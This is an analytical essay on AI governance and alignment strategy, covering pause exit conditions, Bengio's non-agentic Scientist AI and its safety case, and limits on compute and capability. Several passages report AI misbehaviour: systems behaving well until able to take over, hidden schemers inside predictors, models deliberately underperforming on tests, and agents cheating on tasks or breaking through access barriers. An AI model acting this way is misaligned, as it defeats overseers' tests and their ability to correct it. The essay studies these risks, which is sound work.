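Soares and Yudkowsky want a halt to last until smarter people can work on alignment. Bostrom describes them as proposing a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" who would guide humanity through the transition. McAleese also lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could reduce AI risk.

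The genetic route would probably take more than 30 years, because researchers would first need a safe way to raise intelligence, and then the children would have to grow up and learn the field. With a 1% yearly chance of another disaster, humanity has a 74% chance of getting through 30 years. If building now has a 30% chance of success, the enhanced researchers would need to raise it above 41% to justify the wait. Under Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, they would need to raise it above 64%.

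Those requirements are modest if the plan works as its supporters hope, but whether it would work is much harder to judge. Nobody has produced people far more intelligent than the best living mathematicians, and it isn't clear that intelligence is what alignment research lacks. Running copies of human brains on computers would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody knows how to run such copies either. Inspectors would also have to permit the computing power the copies need, and minds that can copy and edit themselves raise some of the same worries as AI.

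Enhancement also wouldn't remove the need for an exit condition, because other people would still have to decide whether to trust the enhanced researchers' claim that their method would work. The researchers might persuade them with a theory that ordinary scientists could check, even if those scientists could never have discovered it themselves. If the impossibility claim is true, the most that smarter people could do is prove it, which would give governments a good reason to make the ban permanent.

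### Whether anyone could meet an exit condition

Bostrom's model of safety testing shows how much the condition for ending a pause depends on trust in tests. The people deciding whether to launch start out thinking that the system's risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. A single pass would lower their average estimate of the risk to about 20%, and a second pass to about 12%, even if nobody improved the system.

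Those passes are evidence of safety because dangerous systems in the model usually fail the tests. If a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, it passes as often as a safe one, and the average stays at 50% after a thousand tests.

Suppose no test on a weaker system is evidence about a stronger one. This would rule out the most concrete condition suggested in MIRI's draft, a years-long record of success in alignment research, because researchers could build that record only on systems too weak to overpower anyone. A scientific consensus would also need some other basis. A mathematical proof might provide one, but it would apply to a real superintelligence only if the machine matched the proof's assumptions, and engineers would normally check that by testing. A ban that lasted until there was good evidence of safety would then be permanent in practice.

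MIRI's position is less extreme, since Yudkowsky doubts only that people can learn enough from weaker systems. In other fields, a tested theory lets people rely on small experiments, as physics did for the engineers of Viking 1. A theory of how AI systems acquire their goals could let people rely on experiments with weaker systems in a similar way if it explained which features of a weak system remain as it becomes stronger and correctly predicted the behaviour of several generations of AI before anyone built them. The final step to superintelligence would still be untested, so governments would have to decide how much risk to accept.

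Leaders might have to decide whether to end a halt before such a theory exists. Scher and colleagues foresee them weighing the danger that a secret project will succeed against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They could choose to build it without any evidence that alignment works, only because waiting had become more dangerous. If those who design a halt want it to end for a better reason, they should say which results from weaker systems would count before either side knows what the results will be.

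## Systems that are not agents

Most of the universal objections describe an AI that hides its plans, resists shutdown or persuades its overseers to side with it because doing so helps it reach a goal. A system with no goals would have no reason to do these things. If researchers could build one that was also very capable, governments could halt work on agents and still keep some of the benefits people hope to get from advanced AI. Such a system could even be a superintelligence, since the word refers only to ability.

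### What makes a system an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. Affordances are the actions open to a system, from moving a chess piece to spending money online. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system with all three often has situational awareness too, meaning it knows what it is and what is happening around it. It would need that knowledge to plan around its overseers.

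| System | Goals | Ability to act | Knowledge of its own situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Winning | Legal chess moves | None |
| Weather model | None, if its makers train it only to match observations | Producing forecasts | None |
| Chatbot with tools | Those it acquired in training, plus any in its instructions | Running code, browsing the web, sending messages | Often a good deal, sometimes including whether it is being tested |

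A chess engine has a definite goal and pursues it better than any person could, but it is harmless because it knows only chess and can only make chess moves. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs a goal, knowledge of the world and the ability to act in it to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

By this definition, a system needs very little to count as having a goal. A program that sorts things into categories has a preference if its makers give one category twice the weight of another. A weather model tuned to over-predict hurricanes would therefore have a faint goal, though not a worrying one.

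Chatbots are the hardest case. A language model trained only to predict human text has no goals in this sense. But if someone writes a goal at the top of the text, the model will continue as a person with that goal might. If another program then carries out what the model writes and reports back the results, the whole system is an agent, even though the model hasn't changed. So whether a system is an agent depends on how people use the model as well as on how they trained it.

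### Tool AI and AI services

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early proposal for such a system in a 2012 critique of MIRI. He thought its researchers had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. A very capable "tool AI" would similarly work out which action best served some aim and explain its reasoning, but would not take the action itself.

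People can easily check a route, but not a plan for redesigning an economy. A tool that searches for the plan with the highest score on some measure may also return one with terrible side effects that the measure left out. The objection about proxies therefore applies even though the tool never acts.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get superhuman abilities from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or testing software. Some of the services would develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without any single system having long-term goals.

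In his 2022 survey of alignment plans, Soares tells an imagined Drexler that either the separate services lack what is central to intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem. Drexler had also suggested a language for the services to share, expressive enough to be helpful but not enough to be dangerous. Soares replies that somebody's undivided system would advance faster and end the world before people with divided systems could save it.

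Whether the services are irrelevant depends on what people want them for. AI that predicts the structure of proteins is very useful to biologists without being general. Soares is thinking of a harder job, stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI, and he may well be right that narrow services can't do it. But governments could try to prevent that by law, and then the services wouldn't have to win a race. The other half of his dilemma is a bigger problem for Drexler, because a collection of services that can develop any new service on request may be general enough to raise the whole alignment problem.

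### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, keeps general intelligence and tries to leave out the goals. Chatbots first learn to imitate human text, and then companies reward them for answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people teaches it to "care" about the consequences of what it says. Scientist AI would learn only to explain its data. In the 2025 paper, it works like this:

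1. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to shorter theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.
2. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right, averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a drug equally well, and one puts the risk of serious harm at 1% and the other at 41%. The inference machine should report 21%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the first theory and report 1%.
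3. The inference machine learns partly from examples that the world model generates. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many games as the rules can produce. Bengio and colleagues hope that science is similar, so that more computing power would make the answers more accurate even without more data.
4. To guard an agent, the system considers the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimates the chance that the agent's proposed action would break at least one of them. If the chance is too high, it blocks the action.

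The system could also help with research by suggesting the experiment that would best distinguish between the leading theories. People would then carry it out.

Most of what people write is opinion, error or salesmanship, so the system needs a way to learn from text without assuming it is true. The design records that "someone wrote X" and treats the truth of X as one possible reason they wrote it. A user can then ask whether X is true, as well as whether people would say so. This is an attempt to solve ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the example of the convincing camera feed, the user would ask for the probability that somebody had tampered with the camera.

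As with ARC's other strategies, the system might instead report what a person watching the feed would believe. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor the truth because a single fact can explain what many different people say. That is plausible when at least some people know the fact. But in ARC's hard cases everyone is fooled, so the truth and the common belief explain what people say equally well.

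### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop this design, began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main publications in 2026 are theoretical. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a non-technical overview in March, and a formal safety case followed in July.

In experiments, researchers at LawZero also found that ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity, and could often identify the sentence where it happened. The researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect its own training in this way, which would give it some of the situational awareness that the design is meant to avoid.

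*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the safety case for the part of the system that estimates probabilities, called the Predictor. The paper's main requirement is that training must never favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause. For example, a company must not publish forecasts from two versions and keep the version whose forecasts came true more often, because a forecast can come true by influencing events.

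They illustrate the effect of such a requirement with a number that moves up or down at each step, in a direction influenced by the published forecast. Up and down are mirror images, so a Predictor with no stake in the outcome must treat them alike. If its forecasts push the number up from 5, they must push it down equally hard from −5. This Predictor can't steer the number to 10, because that would take an upward push from both 5 and −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete.

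Their central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

- chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all the Predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

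They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to miss the danger in 100 turns with each user. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the figure means very little if they aren't. A Predictor that consistently underrated slow psychological harm would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so if one Predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, R would be about one in 10,000.

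The argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards danger. This is an advantage over agents, which are trained to get results. But training also turns a random network into an extremely capable one, and it could make some kinds of danger more common by accident. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that experiments could show that R is large but could not by themselves show that it is small. The theorem follows in a few lines once C is bounded, so the safety case is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

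The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it offers no protection from a hazard that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or groups of interacting Predictors. LawZero still has to work out how to build parts of the system. The safety case sets out what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished method for it.

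### Goals inside a predictor

A predictor might acquire a goal even if nobody gives it one. In an online critique of the 2025 paper, Raymond D argues that a system powerful enough at forming hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever its model of the world doesn't match reality. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly predicts that the design will run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

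Bengio and colleagues answer that the system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. This makes scheming harder but not impossible. The network could have learned to respond in a certain way to certain questions, just as spies who never communicate can act together if they learned the same instructions beforehand. The 2025 paper accepts that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and suggests not mentioning the AI in the questions.

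A goal could also enter through the theories. In 2016 Paul Christiano worried that a theory might fit all the data so far because an agent inside it was choosing what to predict, and that this agent would mislead people once it mattered. Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2025 paper that describing an agent takes extra bits, which sharply reduces the theory's weight. But a short theory can produce agents without describing them, as the laws of physics produced people. They also argue that planning a takeover would use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. This reply is better, but it weakens as computing power grows. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

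### Answers that change events

A predictor with no goals can still change the world, because people act on its predictions. Suppose a trusted system forecasts a 95% chance that a bank will fail this week. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the forecast had been 2%, they would have left their money in the bank, and it would have survived. Both forecasts would have been accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give.

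The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This removes its influence on the outcome but makes the forecast less useful to customers, because people will see it. In the safety case, the Predictor estimates the effects of publishing each forecast. If several would prove accurate once published, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the least harmful.

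For the bank, the program would presumably choose 2%. The AI then needs no preference of its own, but the people who write the rules gain a lot of power, because they decide which self-fulfilling forecasts come true. This is a problem of government more than of alignment, and halting work on agents would not remove it.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. First, agents are more useful because they don't have to wait for people. Someone who takes five minutes to approve each step can approve about a hundred in a working day, while an agent could take that many in a few minutes. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try, but a tool can use only what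 people give it.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer to the second reason. In their design, ordinary software can search databases, run code and choose experiments for the Predictor, under rules people can inspect. If part of that software learns which tools to use, it should be scored on how much it improves predictions, not on its effects on the world. This would recover some of the advantage of acting. Training the Predictor itself on the results of its actions might recover more, but they say it would bring back the pressures the design is meant to exclude.

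They largely concede the first reason. The 2025 paper explains how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, doing that, and reporting the result back. It also says that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more autonomous AI. A guard could refuse dangerous questions, but anyone with their own copy of the system could remove the guard.

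When LawZero announced its July 2026 safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, it said that its current research included agentic extensions of the Predictor. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that he believed the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, Branwen's prediction could come true without disaster. The safety case doesn't show that he is right, because it leaves agents built on the Predictor to later work. Someone would also have to give such an agent a goal, and that goal could be wrong even if the agent's estimates of what its actions would do were honest.

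### Which universal objections still apply

The answer depends on whether people only ask the system questions or also rely on it to guard a powerful agent.

| Objection | When people only ask questions | When the system guards a powerful agent |
|---|---|---|
| A smarter agent is unpredictable | Escapes it, because the system makes no plans | Weakens it, because the guard may foresee what people can't |
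| A proxy breaks under strong optimisation | Mostly escapes it, because better training brings each answer closer to a single correct probability | Leaves it standing, because the agent may find harmful actions that the guard rates as safe |
| Overseers are open to persuasion | Weakens it, because training doesn't reward persuasion, though people may trust answers they can't check | Weakens it, because the agent has to get past the guard as well as the people |
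| Capabilities generalise further than alignment | Weakens it, because the same training produces both accuracy and honesty | Leaves it standing for the agent |
| There is only one critical try | Weakens it, because a system without goals won't resist correction | Leaves it standing |

Soares could raise the problem of generalisation here, as he did for truthful AI, and ask how the system stays honest when its abilities suddenly jump. Bengio and colleagues can reply that a system with better theories of the world will answer factual questions more accurately, and that honest answers are all they want from it. This reply is better than any given for the truthful-AI plan in Soares's dialogue. The reply fails if the system has learned to report something that matches the truth only where people can check, which is the part of ARC's problem that the safety case admits it hasn't solved.

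The critical try is less frightening for a system that only answers questions. People could compare its forecasts with events for years and correct it when it was wrong. But a long record of good forecasts is reassuring only if the system has no hidden goal, because a system with one may be like Yudkowsky's borrower. And if the system guards a superintelligent agent, people might have no chance to correct its first serious mistake.

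The arguments that alignment is impossible mostly don't apply to systems that are not agents. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns systems that keep rewriting themselves, but the Predictor stays the same until people train a new version. They would have to check that version too. Ellen and Landry's argument concerns machinery that can maintain itself without people, but a system that answers questions doesn't need to do that.

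### Agents that other people build

A perfectly safe Scientist AI would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent. As a guard, it protects people only from agents whose developers install it. According to the 2025 paper, a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. LawZero would therefore have to invent a new kind of AI and then keep up with the most capable agents in the world. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier abilities are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. A halt on agents would give LawZero more time to build it.

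Bengio and colleagues say that only global coordination can end the race, and they don't present the design as a substitute for regulation. They hope governments will find it easier to agree if they can get many of AI's benefits more safely. In the simple model of waiting, a useful Scientist AI would raise v, the value of a future in which nobody builds a superintelligent agent. Suppose someone thinks that building such an agent now has a 60% chance of ending well. If v is 0.5, they should prefer building it to a permanent ban on agents. If Scientist AI cured enough diseases to raise v to 0.7, they should prefer the ban.

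But Scientist AI could also make a ban on agents harder to enforce. A system that speeds up every science would speed up AI research too, and a stolen copy would give a secret project most of what it needed to build an agent. A law could avoid this problem by covering non-agentic systems too. The bill from Sanders and Casar would probably do so, since it defines superintelligence mainly by what a system can do. MIRI's draft agreement limits large training runs regardless of their purpose. Under either, LawZero might need an exemption to build its most capable systems.

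Bengio and colleagues don't rule out eventually building a superintelligent agent, because they think people may one day need one to defend against a rogue AI. They would first use Scientist AI to help find out whether a safe one is possible and, if so, how to build it. One of Yudkowsky's objections to handing alignment research to AI is that the AI might be lying. An honest assistant would remove that objection, but it could still be wrong, and people would have to decide how far to trust its answer about a kind of system nobody had run.

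## Limits on capability

Scientist AI leaves out goals, while the other alternative, bounded capability, limits what AI is able to do. People would keep building useful AI but stop before any system, or group of systems, could overpower them.

### Generality, autonomy and overall ability

A limit on generality restricts a system to one kind of task. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins contains no information about people or computer networks, so it can't plan a takeover, however accurate it becomes. Someone might still use it to help design a dangerous virus, because misuse may require only one narrow skill.

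A limit on autonomy restricts what a system does without a person's approval. For example, a company might let a model write code but require a programmer to check and run it. The model can be general and highly capable, but checking its code takes up much of the time the company hoped to save.

A limit on overall ability covers every skill. Nobody knows how to define such a limit in law, so many proposals instead limit training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for.

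Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, combines these limits in his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, people could build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three, but nobody could build a system with all three until its makers could guarantee that it was secure. The condition for lifting this ban is much stricter than the fifty per cent chance of avoiding disaster that Yudkowsky said he would accept. To enforce the ban, Aguirre wants governments to track computing power, cap it by law and in the hardware, and hold developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable.

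Some familiar kinds of system show how the three properties come apart:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | High | Low | Low |
| Protein-structure predictor | Low | Low | High |
| Chatbot without tools | Low | High | High |
| Agent that researches, writes code and uses the internet | High | High | High |

Each property is a matter of degree, so Aguirre's rule depends on what counts as "high." The agents that broke into Hugging Face made their own plans and were skilled hackers, and the models behind them could do many other jobs. A strict reading of the rule would forbid systems that companies already run, while a loose reading might permit much more dangerous ones. A chatbot with only two of the properties can also easily gain the third if a customer connects it to tools.

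Microsoft wants to limit autonomy through rules for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft from September that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

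A code like this limits a model only if the model obeys it, and getting a model to obey is an alignment problem. Google DeepMind told its theorem-proving agents not to cheat, and 14% cheated anyway. Denying a model internet access doesn't depend on its cooperation in the same way, although agents at OpenAI have broken through such barriers too.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the US government limit the speed of AI progress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

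A speed limit on AI development doesn't cap capability, so by itself it only postpones superintelligence. If companies would otherwise build it in three years and the law halved their pace, researchers would have six years to find an alignment method.

### Which objections need a system smarter than people

The objection that a smarter agent is unpredictable doesn't apply to a system less capable than its overseers, because they can check its plans. Such a system is also less likely to talk a careful team out of using the off switch. But these benefits depend on its ability at the relevant skill. A system that is poor at physics and brilliant at persuasion may be less capable than its overseers on average and still talk them out of shutting it down.

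The argument about the first critical try depends on whether people could stop the system, not on whether it is smarter than they are. People might easily switch off a single system that is smarter than they are, yet be unable to stop a hundred thousand copies of a less intelligent one. A limit on training restricts the ability of each copy but not the number of copies, so people would also need to limit the computing power used to run a model.

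The other objections apply even to systems that are not smarter than people. Vaid's agents gamed a faulty test, a small example of a proxy becoming unreliable under optimisation, and good behaviour can fail to carry over to new situations at any level of ability. People can correct these failures if they notice them before an AI reaches the point where it could overpower humanity. But if Soares is right about the sharp left turn, a system could go from well below that point to well above it during one training run.

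The undecidability theorems apply to programs of every size, including spreadsheets. They matter less for weak systems because people can undo those systems' mistakes and so don't need certainty about them. Ellen and Landry's self-sufficient machinery might not need to be very intelligent, so the best protection against it is a limit on autonomy that keeps mines and factories dependent on human workers.

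### Finding the point

To stop development in time, people need to know how far a system is from being able to overpower them. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that they have no good scale for measuring this. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. A regulator therefore can't set a meaningful limit at "20% below the danger level".

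A regulator could still set a limit using only a ranking of systems by capability. If people have lived safely with one system for years, a second system that is worse at everything is probably safe too, at least in similar use. This supports a limit at or below the level of systems people already know well, but it doesn't show how much higher the limit could safely go. That favours setting the limit early and low, which would mean giving up whatever good the next few generations of AI would have done.

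Even ranking models by capability requires reliable tests. In November 2026, METR reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which would make it seem safer to release than it is.

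The pace of progress can also change without warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI models using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts material it has not seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If the danger began 0.1 below the current level, people would have about four and a half years to prepare on the old trend, but less than eight months on the new one.

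### How a fixed computing limit wears out

Training computation is easier to measure than ability, but a given amount of it buys more ability every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Suppose a government forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations and never changes the limit. After t years, a run at the limit will be worth this many operations at today's efficiency:

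- 10^26 × 6^t

After three years the multiplier is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. A company could then obey the law and still train a model that would take about 2 × 10^28 operations today. The multiplier depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Sixfold | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

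The true rate for runs at a fixed limit may be lower than sixfold, because some improvements help only very large runs. It may also rise as AI systems take over more of the research. Either way, a fixed limit restricts capability less the longer it is delayed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. At the sixfold rate, after 18 months a run within a computing limit chosen today could achieve what now takes about 15 times as much computing.

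A limit of 10^26 operations might already be too high to stop much. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had generally assumed they used more. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that same week against a threshold of 10^25 for safety rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that threshold about 100 times below the compute used for the leading models, but the gap would be less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models.

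*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The worry is that a secret project would need fewer chips than their planners had assumed. About 25,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in three months. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, after three years about 120 chips could match the result in the same time. Those 120 chips would cost less than $4 million at 2025 prices.

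Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the effect depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26, and better methods have since cut the computation needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26. That is a fair reason to worry less about secret projects in 2026, but it won't hold for long if the computation needed keeps falling.

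### Lower limits, less research or better tests

A government could lower the limit as algorithms improve. To cancel out sixfold annual gains, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^24, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, after about two and a half years. After just over five years it would be 10^22, which a single H100 can perform in about eight months. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and the law would restrict many scientists and small firms with no interest in superintelligence. Sacks already objects that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. A falling limit can therefore gain a few years, but then becomes very hard to enforce.

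The limit would last longer if algorithms improved more slowly, which is why MIRI would restrict research as well. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a less restrictive version in which companies shift computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers. In their example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. Each company would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

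Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company might rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities research as safety work, and some jobs are both. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. A cap on the share of computing power used for research is also a weak limit on a growing company. If a company cut that share from 66% to 20% but doubled its total computing power every year, it would be using as much for research as before within 21 months.

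The first step in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would avoid most of the classifying by temporarily forbidding all improvements to frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. For example, companies might have to use all their computing power to run existing models. This rule is simple to check, but if it covered all research, it would also stop alignment experiments that involve training, and the extra time is partly meant for such experiments.

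Regulators could also limit models' capability directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the measure that Cotra and Denain studied. No company would cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Because loss measures what training achieved, a company couldn't use a more efficient algorithm to get around a limit on loss, as it could with a limit on computing.

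But a model can gain a lot of ability after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. A limit on pretraining loss would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

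Tests of the finished model would reflect those gains, but only after the company has built it. If the model is far above the limit, someone could already steal or release it, or the company could lose control of it. A computing limit can stop a training run before it starts. Regulators would therefore do best to use both, setting the computing limit low enough to allow for models that are more capable than expected and using tests to show when to lower it further.

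### Whether a safe system is too weak to help

In his 2022 list of lethalities, Yudkowsky argued that a weak AI would not save anybody, because someone else would build a strong one. He thought some AI would have to carry out a "pivotal act" drastic enough to prevent others from doing so. His stand-in example was melting all the world's advanced graphics chips. He wrote that nobody had named an act that was drastic enough, that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, and that people couldn't already perform without it.

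A developer could build only systems that are safe simply because they are weak. This approach can protect the world only if one of these systems is also able to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thinks that would take a far more capable system than any that is safe because of its weakness.

In his response to the list, Christiano argues that no single act has to be decisive. AI systems can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up the opportunities that a hostile AI would have used to grow. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds an AI that takes over, the world has a 12% chance of getting through 20 years. If many modest improvements, none of them enough alone, together cut the yearly risk to 2%, that chance rises to 67%.

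This answers the demand for one dramatic act well, but it gives less support to a fixed limit on capability. Christiano expects well-behaved systems to keep improving alongside the dangerous ones. A fixed limit would stop the defenders' systems from improving, while anyone who broke the limit could build more capable ones. The yearly risk might fall to 2% at first, then rise as secret training runs became cheaper.

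If governments enforce the limit, though, inspectors and police are the main people stopping other developers. AI only has to help them, for instance by analysing satellite images for hidden data centres or finding security flaws before attackers do. Systems weak enough to be safe might do both. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop superintelligence by treaty, which people could do without any AI. His dilemma is therefore a much stronger objection to a single company's hope that its own safe system will protect everybody than to a limit enforced by law.

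### One developer's limit and everybody's

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the ability of each developer's strongest system, and L the limit. If only the first developer adopts the limit, the strongest system in the world has this ability:

- max(min(a₁, L), a₂, a₃, …)

Suppose the three leading developers' systems score 100, 95 and 90 on some scale of capability, and the first developer limits itself to 80. The world's strongest system then scores 95, a few months behind where it would have been. If all three developers must obey the limit, the strongest system scores 80, unless somebody cheats. Microsoft's code can make Microsoft's own models less dangerous, but it does not affect other developers' models.

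In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive hopes that one company's example will spread to others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and say so, rival companies become interested in it too. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

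A limit on capability is harder to spread by example. A company loses little by letting evaluators in, but if it stops improving its models, its rivals can take its customers, and they gain more by ignoring its example than by following it. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Under Pachocki's common limits, each company would lose less if they all joined, but any of them could still leave.

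Amodei therefore also wants legislation. His outline includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he has begun some of the outlined steps voluntarily. Nesov notes that Anthropic has delayed one large training run until January 2027. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same worry is also an objection, though a weaker one, to a speed limit that applies only in America. He also wants export controls and coordination with China.

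The SAFE AI Act would bind all American companies, even those that don't want a limit, which no company's code can do. Developers elsewhere could choose whether to follow it, as OpenAI can with Microsoft's code, and China's best models would become the next term in the formula.
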